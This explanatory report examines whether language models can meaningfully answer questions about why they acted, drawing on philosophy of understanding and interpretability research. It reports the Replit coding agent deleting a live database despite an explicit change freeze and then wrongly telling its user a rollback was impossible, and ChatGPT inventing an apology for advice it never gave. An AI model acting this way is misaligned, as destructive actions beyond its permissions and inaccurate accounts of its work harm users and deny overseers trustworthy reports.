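# Does it make sense to ask a language model why it acted if it may not understand the question?

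## What happens when someone asks a language model why it acted?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and then trained further to converse and carry out tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok run on such models. Because they reply in ordinary language, people question them as they would a colleague, asking why they said something, refused a request or deleted a file. In this report, a why question is one put to a model about why it said or did something, and a self-explanation is the model's reply. The term doesn't assume anything about how the model produces the reply. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an experimental study of such replies, also uses it without implying that the model looks inward. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a model understands a why question at all, and some of the doubters conclude that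 the reply is worthless.

In a much-discussed case from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. (An agent is a language model connected to tools that carry out some of its text as commands.) Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which according to Fortune (2025) held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked in response to empty queries, and broken an explicit instruction to wait for human approval. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part."

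The agent also wrote that nobody could get the data back. In Lemkin's posts, collected in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), it claims that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, is impossible and that it has destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin then found that the rollback worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide lists database changes among the things a rollback undoes.

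In these replies, the agent was right about the deletion, which Replit's chief executive confirmed, but wrong about the rollback, as Lemkin could find out by trying one. Only its remark about panicking addressed why it had acted, and that was the one part Lemkin had no obvious way to check. The agent made all these statements in the same assured and contrite tone. Later agents have apologised in much the same way, including the one in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

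A month after the Replit affair, on 11 August 2025, the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok why. The South China Morning Post's *Musk's Grok AI suspended from X after Gaza 'genocide' claims* quotes a reply that blamed Grok's own posts accusing Israel and the US of genocide in Gaza. RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025) reports that Grok also cited bugs, X's policy on hateful conduct and flagged answers. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes a reply that said the reason "remains unclear" and described, in the third person, what "Grok itself claimed" in deleted posts. Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory answers, including a denial that Grok had been suspended. Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually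 know why it was suspended."

Musk's remark is easy to accept because X, not Grok, suspended the account. No amount of self-knowledge would let a chatbot know what a social network's staff had decided. Replit's agent is the harder case because it had issued the commands itself.

In *No, They Aren't Doing That*, a lesson from an online course about language models, Bergstrom and West admit that they have asked models "why did you just do that?" They now regard the question as a trap. They argue that a model cannot reflect on its past actions and report the motives behind them, so it can only guess at a plausible answer. They compare it to Leonard Shelby, the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and has to piece together what he has been doing. When ChatGPT's explanation for an error was "I misremembered it," they objected that a model neither remembers nor misremembers when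 it answers. Whether they are right depends partly on how a model produces its reply.

### How a model produces a reply

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", to take an example from Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow:

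P(next token | all the tokens before it)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of "To be or not to", after which "be" should get the highest probability. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred such steps. Most chatbots choose partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. This process is enough to explain Grok's conflicting stories, because users asked in different words and in different threads, each question started a new run, and nothing ensured that the runs would agree.

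The sequence the model works from is called its context. In a chat, it contains the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. An agent's context usually also contains the commands it has issued and their output. Anything in the context can shape the reply, whether or not it is true. The AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation that opened with a complaint about ChatGPT's advice on when to plant radishes. ChatGPT had given no such advice, but it apologised and offered a plausible explanation, saying it had given generic timing better suited to summer crops like tomatoes or beans.

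To get from the context to the next token, the network turns each token in the context into a list of numbers and revises that list through many layers of arithmetic. The user does not see these intermediate numbers, which are called activations. In each layer, a step called attention lets the numbers for one token draw on the numbers for others, weighted by relevance. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy," attention lets the model connect "it" with "class". In models that generate text, a token cannot draw on the tokens that follow it.

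Suppose a model has given an answer and is now explaining it. The new computation can draw on the activations at earlier positions as well as the words there. Those activations depend only on the text up to that point, so as long as the context stays intact, they are the same numbers that led to the answer. The model may therefore have access to some trace of how the answer came about, but people have argued for some time about whether it uses that trace. *AI chatbots don't know why they did it*, a LessWrong post, asserts that a chatbot remembers only what it wrote and immediately forgets its "thought process". One reader objected that the model reconstructs the earlier computation whenever the conversation continues, and could let it affect the follow-up answer. Another doubted that a new pass through the network leaves enough layers to do much with such a reconstruction. The post's author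 conceded a weakness in the argument but still thought that chatbots probably confabulate, meaning that they make up a sincere-sounding account of their reasons to fit the facts. Eftekharizadeh (2026) states the open question more exactly in *What Would Falsify It?*. A self-explanation comes from a further pass through the network, and "nothing guarantees" that this pass touches the representation that drove the decision.

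Training explains why the reply sounds the way it does. In pretraining, the network first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text from websites, books and articles. The resulting model continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it on examples of good conversation and then adjust it towards the replies that human raters prefer. Raters can tell whether an explanation reads well much more easily than whether it accurately describes the computation that produced the answer. The LessWrong post's author remarks that such training has no way to reward accurate explanations over human-like ones. Some researchers have since begun to train for accuracy directly. *Would this change your answer?* describes a method that edits a prompt, records whether the model's behaviour changes, and trains the model to predict the result.

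Many current models have also been trained to write out their reasoning before they respond. This reasoning text consists of ordinary tokens and becomes part of the context, so the model can draw on it in everything it writes afterwards.

### Explanations before, with and after the act

People use the word "explanation" for texts that stand in very different relations to the act they explain, and the order of writing makes most of the difference. Write x for the context, a for the answer or act, and e for the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes systems that explain and then predict from systems that predict and then explain. In symbols, the model generates the pair in one of two ways:

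- explanation first: P(e | x) × P(a | x, e)
- answer first: P(a | x) × P(e | x, a)

The words of the explanation can help produce the answer in the upper line, where the answer depends on them, but not in the lower line, where the answer already exists when the model starts to explain it.

Reasoning text written before an act belongs to the upper line. The LessWrong post, though sceptical, finds "firmer ground" here because models score better on tests when they write out their working, which suggests that they often use it. But the working may not mention everything that mattered. Reasoning text also differs from the running commentary ("I'm analyzing...") that many products display while the user waits. Bergstrom and West say those messages are summaries meant to impress or persuade, not descriptions of what the model is doing.

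Sometimes a user asks for an answer and an explanation in the same prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), Microsoft researcher Sarkar uses the example "What is the capital of France? Explain your answer." The model still writes one token at a time, so either the answer or the explanation comes first. But the request for an explanation is in the context from the start and can change the answer. Sarkar allows that the answer may be more coherent and better justified as a result, but he denies that this makes the explanation a report of how the model arrived at the answer.

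An explanation requested after the act belongs entirely to the lower line. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) takes an answer the model has already produced and asks the model to justify it without changing it. In Eftekharizadeh's starker version, the model picks an option in a multiple-choice question, the prompt continues "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model continues from there. Lemkin's questions to the Replit agent were of this kind, as are most why questions people ask after something has gone wrong. A model may well write new reasoning text before it answers such a question, but that text is used to produce the explanation and is not a record of the reasoning that preceded the act.

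### The argument that asking is pointless

Bergstrom and West start from what a model cannot look back on, and Sarkar from what it cannot reach inside itself. Another route to the same conclusion starts from understanding. In its strong form it draws on positions like that of *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, a philosophical paper which holds that a speaker's intentions help to determine what words mean on a given occasion, and which concludes that the text these models generate means nothing. If a model's own words mean nothing, it is hard to see how it could grasp anyone else's. From there the argument runs:

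1. The model does not understand the question.
2. Whoever does not understand a question can answer it truly only by luck.
3. An answer that is true only by luck tells the listener nothing.
4. So asking is pointless.

Only (1) is about language models. Steps (2) and (3) are general claims about questions and answers, and both are somewhat plausible. For (2), if someone who knows no Hungarian is asked in Hungarian why the shop is shut, and picks the right reply from a list of Hungarian sentences, they have picked it by chance. For (3), a stopped clock shows the correct time twice a day, but nobody learns the time from it. The LessWrong post comes close to (2) when it says that a chatbot's explanation can match its earlier reasoning "only by coincidence", but the reason it gives is that the chatbot lacks memory, not that it lacks understanding.

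In this argument, "pointless" means pointless as a way to find out why the model acted. Sarkar, who would have chatbots preface every self-explanation with a disclaimer, still thinks these explanations can prompt users to examine an answer critically. The meaning of "truly" is more contested. Sarkar judges an explanation by whether it matches the mechanism, meaning the training data, parameters and activations involved in producing the output. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) replies that someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make the answer make sense, not a description of the mechanism. It adds that people who give such reasons cannot observe the mechanism in their own brains either.

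People seldom spell out the opposite argument, but they act on it. It holds that the model understands the question, as its fluent and relevant reply seems to show, that whoever understands a question about their own conduct can answer it, and that the model's answer can therefore be believed. The headline of The New Arab's *Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide* (2025) gave as fact the cause that Grok had named, when neither X nor xAI had published one. Lemkin at first believed the agent's claim that the rollback was impossible. Sarkar recounts the case of the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify a decision beforehand by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was.

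## Do language models understand the question?

The argument that asking is pointless rests on its first premise, that the model does not understand the question. But "understand" has several senses, and a why question involves more than one thing to understand. A model could understand every word of "Why did you delete the database?" without understanding what led it to do so. People nevertheless tend to accept or reject the premise as a whole.

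### What "understand" could mean

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so anyone who asks whether language models understand has to say which system they mean and what they expect it to understand. The system might be language models as a class, one trained model, a model with tools attached, or a model together with the person prompting it. In Lemkin's case, the system was a model with tools and probably a record of its own commands in its context. Without that record, the same model would have had much less information to answer from.

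To show how much depends on the relation itself, Chen and colleagues invent two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of distances for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newton's laws:

d = ½ × g × t²

Here t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, so the answer for two seconds is 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects real measurements. On the test in the example, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. A scientist called Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode disagrees, because EQUATION has captured something about why objects fall as they do. The two scientists agree on all the facts about the programs.

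Dr Decode holds a model-based account, on which a system understands something by having the right internal properties, such as certain representations or procedures. EQUATION, unlike LOOK-UP, represents how distance depends on time. It is hard to specify which internal properties count and to detect them reliably. The properties also have to contribute to the system's performance. Few people would say that someone understood Newton's law of gravitation if their brain encoded it but they kept misapplying it.

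On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. This need not favour LOOK-UP, because the relevant ability may go beyond a test score. If someone asks about 2.5 seconds and the table has no entry for it, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. The philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to questions of the form "What if things had been different?", which a bare table handles badly. The difficulty with this account is that any set of tests is finite, while the ability should extend beyond it. Models can also do well on a popular test and then do worse when someone changes the data slightly.

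Some people think understanding requires more than the right internal structure and abilities. One further requirement is the right causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has got to know a patient called Alex. Conversations with a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone who feels that the therapist understands only the Alex it has met thinks that history matters too. Another requirement is experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't experienced it, even though she knows the word.

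### The words, the act and the model itself

Applying the framework to a why question means separating three things the model might understand. The first is the words, including what deleting is, what a database is, and that "why" is a request for a reason or a cause. The second is the act, a particular event in which an agent ran certain commands during a freeze on changes. The third is the model itself, since the question is about what in the model led to those commands.

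A system can understand one of these and not the others. When users asked Grok about its suspension, it handled the words but had no information about X's decision. ChatGPT responded aptly to the wording of the radish complaint, though the advice did not exist. A colleague of Lemkin's who read the agent's log could understand the deletion in detail while knowing nothing about the inside of the model. Nearly all the philosophical arguments against machine understanding are about understanding the words.

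### The Chinese room

The most famous of them comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. His immediate target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People say no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could answer such questions too.

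Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies the symbols only by their shape. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the incoming symbols as questions about stories and his own as answers, and the answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he has done everything a computer does when it answers such questions by following a program, he concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

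The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes Searle's argument against "Strong AI" as two premises and a conclusion. "Strong AI" is his name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands.

- (a) If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
- (b) Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
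- (c) So strong AI is false.

Many critics agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but hold that the whole system does. The system includes the man, the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

David Cole and Ned Block reply that Searle would then resemble someone with multiple personalities, with two minds in one head. Cole imagines asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. The answers would not describe Searle. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it isn't Searle, and his failure to understand it is poor evidence that nobody does.

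Defenders of the robot reply concede more. They accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it a body with cameras and arms. Searle responds by adding a camera to his thought experiment. Its output reaches him as more symbols, which he processes by more rules, and he still does not learn what a hamburger is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot's head may be the wrong sort of causal link between symbols and the world, but that this does not show every causal link would be wrong.

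The systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, because premise (b) counts against strong AI only if the man's ignorance is also the system's, which the critics dispute. But Searle is right that the reply offers no positive reason to think the system understands. For language models, such reasons would have to come from what they can do or from what goes on inside them, and Searle would accept neither. He grants the room perfect performance from the start, and argues that a person could follow any formal procedure, however sophisticated, without understanding anything. That includes a language model's arithmetic, which a person could in principle work through by hand with enough paper and time. So Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* is too quick to declare the argument "fatally undermined by large language models" if its only grounds are that the models perform well.

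Searle thinks the room lacks something that brains produce through their physical and chemical make-up. He accepts that a machine could understand, since he regards people as machines, but he denies that running a program is ever enough. In later work he tied understanding closely to consciousness, which in Chen and colleagues' terms amounts to requiring experience. Someone who does not share that requirement has little reason to accept his verdict on language models.

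### The look-up machine

Block's own thought experiment threatens ability-based accounts more directly. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block starts from a definition of conversational intelligence as the disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone might say, then argues that a machine could have this disposition and no intelligence at all. His machine extends LOOK-UP to conversation. As Millière and Buckner describe it, the machine searches a giant database of all possible exchanges for whatever the user has typed and returns the matching reply.

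Nobody could build Block's machine. If each of a hundred successive words allowed only ten sensible choices, it would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be conceivable. If it is, two systems could behave alike in every possible conversation while only one of them was intelligent, and the difference would lie in how they process information. Block allows that intelligent processing could be very unlike ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because their psychology worked on quite different principles.

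A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. For instance, one might point to what happens when a conversation runs longer than the longest entry in the database. Even if Block is right, his argument applies to language models only if they work as his machine does, and Millière and Buckner deny that they do. Models memorise some passages of their training text word for word, but they also produce text that appears nowhere in it, and their capacity to memorise is limited.

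A more careful sceptic says that models only fill in gaps between memorised examples, and points to cases where a small change of wording makes their performance collapse. This is a claim about how far an ability extends, so experiments can test it, and the answer may differ from one generation of models to the next.

### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller aimed their argument at language models in particular. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well, but one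 day the remaining islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

The story illustrates Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text there is. A language model learns from form alone, the marks that make up text. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which Bender and Koller take to be what the speaker wants to communicate. The marks alone do not reveal that relation.

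Critics have attacked each step. The claim that models learn from form alone fits many current models poorly, since they also take in images, and agents run commands and read the output. Searle would very likely reply that images only give a model more symbols, as he said of the input from a robot's camera. Millière and Buckner cite an argument that adjusting a model to human preferences can give its internal states the function of tracking the world, which pretraining on text might not do.

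Other critics question whether words need a connection to something outside language to have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, cite "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful even though there is no obvious object to point to. On their view, such terms get their meaning from their connections to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those connections. Millière and Buckner are not fully persuaded, because the statistical relations a model learns may only imitate the inferences that give a concept its role.

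A speaker also doesn't have to work out the relation between a name and its bearer alone. According to Saul Kripke's theory of reference, a person who knows almost nothing about Napoleon can still refer to him, because a chain of earlier speakers connects their use of the name to him. Models learned the name from people who belong to that chain. Critics object that passing on a name requires intending to use it as others do, and whether models have intentions is a separate question.

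A current chatbot will give usable advice if asked the islander's question about fending off a bear with sticks, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller could answer that the chatbot is merely an octopus that has overheard more messages. But their example was supposed to show a lack of understanding through behaviour, and it no longer does. Their remaining claim is that the chatbot lacks a connection to the world, which makes understanding depend on a system's causal history.

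Bender developed the theme with Timnit Gebru and two other colleagues in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Most of that paper deals with the costs and harms of ever larger models, but its title gave sceptics a slogan. A stochastic parrot strings words together according to how likely they are to be combined, without reference to meaning, and the reader supplies the sense. The slogan conflates the point about contact with the world and a separate claim, which researchers can check, that the model contains only statistics about sequences of words.

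### What researchers have found inside

People often defend that claim by pointing to how models are trained. They argue that because a model learned by predicting the next token, it only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks the later training, which optimises models for other things, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The same logic would imply that people do nothing but reproduce, because natural selection favours reproduction. Exposing the fallacy only removes an argument against understanding and doesn't give a reason to think that models understand.

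Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for signs of understanding in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks. They treat understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers of it, which concern concepts, facts and principles.

Conceptual understanding connects the different forms in which the same thing appears. A model processes hundreds of descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, and it will predict text better if it represents them all in the same way. Templeton and colleagues (2024) looked for such shared representations in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The activations in a layer of the network define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space, and the further the point lies along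 it, the more strongly the network represents the corresponding thing. Because features overlap, the researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each set of activations down into a few features from a very large collection.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and to pictures of it, and reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. To find out whether the model used this feature, the researchers fixed its value at ten times the normal maximum. Before the change, Claude said it had no physical form when asked about it. Afterwards, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." So the feature helps to produce talk of the bridge, rather than just accompanying it. Researchers still argue about how reliably sparse autoencoders identify the features a model uses, but an intervention like this is much better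 evidence than a correlation.

The next tier is understanding the state of the world, including how it changes. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs it traps, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square. The model never saw a board or the rules, but it reliably predicted legal moves, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had kept out of the training data.

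To see how it managed this, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that try to read off the state of each square from the activations. Their best probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues later showed that much simpler probes would do, provided they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A probe of this kind calculates

w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a direction in the space of activations and b is a constant. A positive score means that the feature is present. Both teams then altered the activations so that they encoded a different board, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

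Like the octopus, Othello-GPT had only form to learn from, yet it recovered the board behind the form. This counts against the idea that the model contains only statistics about sequences. It doesn't refute Bender and Koller, who could say that a pattern matching the board isn't yet *about* a board. Beckmann and Queloz are cautious about generalizing the result. Othello is a closed world with perfect information, and towards the end of a game the model seemed to rely less on its internal board, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were good enough.

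Principled understanding, the highest tier, is a grasp of the rule behind many facts. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on sums that wrap around at 113, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12, so 55 + 71 = 13 (126 − 113). The network first memorised its training examples (LOOK-UP) and failed on new ones. After around 10,000 passes through the examples, it had learned a general rule (EQUATION), and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%.

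The researchers were able to work out the equation. The network treats numbers as rotations around a circle, combines the rotations for a and b, and gives every candidate answer c a score, in essence

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The network adds up this cosine for five values of k, each corresponding to a circle that turns at a different speed. For the correct answer, 13, the bracket comes to 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so every cosine is 1. For the wrong answer 14, a circle with k = 1 gives 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. A circle with k = 20 would give only 0.44, so combining several circles makes the right answer easier to distinguish from wrong ones.

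Both of these are toy networks built for one task, though researchers have since found comparable circuits in large commercial models. But a large model seldom relies on one mechanism. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 runs several at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and the model combines the two to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a motley mix of memorised text, crude shortcuts and mechanisms that deserve to count as understanding.

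Researchers found a circuit that correctly handles the logical form of simple arguments, but other mechanisms that react to content sometimes outweigh it. For example, one valid argument says that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. The model is less willing to accept this argument than one of similar form about fruit. People also use shortcuts, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people have a distinctive ability to override them and to look for a few principles that explain many things. They see no comparable drive in models.

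When someone asks a model why it did something, a good answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. The model might draw on a representation of what happened, or it might have a habit of responding to complaints with apologies. ChatGPT's apology over the radishes seems to come from such a habit.

### What proving theorems shows

Language models have proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades. On an ability-based account, this is about as strong as evidence gets that they understand the mathematics and the language used to state it. They had no existing proof to copy, and a proof that a computer has checked step by step cannot succeed by sounding plausible. On a model-based account, the evidence is indirect but strong, because it is hard to see how a table of stored answers could produce a new proof. The proofs don't show what structure the models use instead, or whether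 they use anything like it in ordinary conversation.

The theorems are much weaker evidence about whether models meet the added requirements. Mathematics is an odd test for someone who thinks a word gets its meaning through contact with what it stands for, since nobody has physical contact with prime numbers. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience learns nothing from a proof about whether the model understands. On every account, the theorems concern mathematics, and a model could prove one without being able to explain why it tried a particular lemma first.

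Newer models have also overcome one limit that Beckmann and Queloz described. They distinguished applying principles learned in training from discovering new ones on the spot, and thought models were typically weak at discovery. Their main evidence was models' performance on ARC-AGI, a family of puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version. Later models have scored far higher.

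### Is the dispute about a word?

Because there are so many accounts of understanding, the two sides may agree about language models and disagree only about the word "understand". Chen and colleagues give an example of this, in which four scientists debate whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded its internal representations, one has its test results, one has studied its training history, and one asks whether it has ever felt anxious. Unless they say what they mean by understanding, they will talk past each other even if all their findings are correct.

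Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed the debate in 2023 and reached a related conclusion. They thought there might be distinct modes of understanding, with different strengths and limits, and that science needed to study these instead of looking for a single human kind. The LessWrong post's case against chatbots' explanations is based on memory, so it doesn't depend on whether chatbots understand.

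Searle anticipated this objection. He agreed with critics that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that borderline cases call for a decision ("of course, of course"). But he said his argument needed only clear cases, such as his own understanding of English and his adding machine's lack of any understanding.

He was right that borderline cases don't make the whole question verbal, and parts of this dispute are about facts. Nobody knew whether Othello-GPT keeps track of the board until researchers looked. If they had found only counts of which move tends to follow which, "parrot" would have been a good description of it. Whether models have experiences may also be a question of fact, though there is no accepted way to measure them. The verbal part of the dispute is about which facts to call "understanding". One can postpone that choice by asking, for each target, what a model would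 need in order to answer a why question well.

### Where the premise is true

If premise (1) is about understanding the words of the question, it is false of current chatbots on an ability-based account, because they can rephrase a why question, tell it apart from a request for justification, and respond to versions that nobody has written before. On a model-based account it is probably false too, given what researchers have found about concepts, though any particular reply may come from a shallow mechanism. Some people also require a certain causal history. For some philosophers, links to the world that run through human writers are enough, which makes the premise false. Others require direct perception or an intention to communicate, and on their view the premise may well be true. If understanding requires experience, the premise is true unless models have experiences. On Searle's view,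 it is true of anything that merely runs a program, whatever it can do.

Whether a model understands the act it is asked about depends heavily on the context. Grok had no information about why X had suspended its account, so it did not understand the suspension under any theory of understanding. Replit's agent correctly reported that it had deleted the database during a freeze, but it was wrong about what a rollback would do. Woodward would test understanding with that kind of question, about how things could go differently, so the agent understood the deletion only partly. The requirement of causal history is easier to meet here than for words such as "strawberry", because the agent's own commands caused the deletion, while it had never had any contact with a strawberry.

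None of the evidence so far shows that a language model understands questions about itself. On a model-based account of understanding, it would have to represent its own processing in a form that it uses when it explains itself. Beckmann and Queloz mention features that track how confident a model is in what it knows, which is a start but far from a representation of why it ran a command. On an ability-based account, the model would have to say correctly what it would have done if the instructions or the data had been different. A model can know a great deal about bridges, board games and prime numbers without being able to do that.

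## What would a true answer be, and does the model have reasons to report?

Someone who asks a model "Why did you do that?" may be asking for a cause, a motivating reason or a justification. The same reply can be true as an answer to one of these questions and false as an answer to another, so no one can say whether the model answered truly without knowing which question was meant.

### One rejection, three answers

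Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and the model rejects Maria's application. She earns $3,000 a month, has changed jobs three times in two years, and lives in a poor part of town. With the new loan, her repayments would be $1,350 a month, or 45% of her income. The bank's limit is 40%.

Suppose also that investigators can find out everything about how the model reached its decision. They find that it never calculated the 45%, and that it treated her job changes as a sign of unreliable income only because of her postcode. If her address had been in a wealthy district, the model would have treated the same job history as a sign of ambition and approved the loan.

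If Maria asks why the model rejected her, there are three possible answers. The cause was her postcode, which biased how the model read the rest of her file. The motivating reason, the consideration the model acted on, was her record of changing jobs. The justification was that her repayments would exceed the limit. A justification is a consideration that makes an act right, here by the bank's rules, whether or not it helped produce the act.

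A model that has the file and the rules may well tell Maria about the 40% limit. That answer is true, and anyone can check it with a calculator. But if she takes the limit as the motivating reason, she may pay off a debt, apply again and get rejected again. The model could also have produced this answer from the file and the rules alone, without knowing anything about its own decision.

### Anscombe and Davidson on acting for a reason

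The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe built a theory of action around the why question. In *Intention* (1957), she proposed that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons* sets out three circumstances in which the question does not apply.

One is that the agent didn't know what they were doing. In Singh's example, someone sprays their lawn with grass killer, thinking it is weed killer. They can only express surprise if asked "Why are you spraying grass killer on your lawn?", but they can answer "Why are you spraying your lawn?" by saying they want to kill the weeds. So an action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

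The loan decision works the same way. "Why did you reject Maria's application?" asks for a reason, and if the model acts for reasons, it has one to give. "Why did you hold her postcode against her?" should get the reply "I was not aware I was doing that". O'Brien's *Actions and questions* calls such a reply corrective because it contradicts an assumption in the question, as "I didn't steal the tarts!" does when someone asks why you stole them. A model that always offers a reason will wrongly answer every question that needs a corrective reply. ChatGPT made this mistake when it was asked why it had given bad advice about radishes and offered an explanation, although it had given no such advice.

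The question also doesn't apply to involuntary movements, such as the jolt people sometimes feel as they fall asleep. It doesn't apply either when the reply gives only evidence or a cause. Someone who says they will go for a run, and supports this with evidence that they will, is making a prediction rather than expressing an intention. By the same standard, a model that says "because my training data contained many rejections like this" has named a cause of its decision, but not a reason for it.

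Anscombe and O'Brien disagree about the reply "No particular reason". Anscombe thought that someone who gives it accepts the question "Why?", just as someone who answers "None" accepts the question of how much money is in their pocket. O'Brien objects that asking "Why?" assumes there is a reason, whereas someone can ask "How much?" without assuming there is any money. She concludes that the question "Why?" doesn't apply to some intentional actions. For language models, the reply itself matters more than this dispute. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so if one picks seven when asked for a number, "No particular reason" may be the whole truth about why.

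Anscombe also held that reasons are not causes. She thought a motive interprets an action. To say that love of truth made a man speak up is to say "He did this in that he loved the truth", not to name an event that caused him to speak. Donald Davidson replied in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. His best-known argument starts from the fact that people often have a reason for doing something but do it for a different reason. A human loan officer might know about both Maria's debts and her job changes, but reject her because of the job changes alone. Either would make sense of the rejection, but Davidson would say that only the job changes caused it.

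Critics answer that a belief and a desire can cause an action in the wrong way. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason. The example shows that causing an action is not enough to make something the agent's reason, but it doesn't refute Davidson's claim that a reason must cause the action.

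If he is right, a self-explanation that gives a motivating reason makes a causal claim, and an experiment can refute it. Someone could lower the debts in Maria's file and run the model again. If it still rejected her, and no other factor had taken their place, the debts were not its reason. On Anscombe's view, such experiments are less direct evidence. But even she would have trouble accepting the 45% as the model's reason. On Singh's reading, a consideration becomes an agent's reason because the agent sees it as making sense of the action, and the model had not considered the 45%.

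### Does a true answer have to describe the mechanism?

Sarkar instead asks whether an explanation represents facts about how the system produced its output. He calls explanations that do "mechanismal". His examples include those from LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. Sarkar argues that if a model cannot draw on such facts when it explains itself, its explanation cannot reflect them, "accurately or otherwise". He calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they are supposed to explain.

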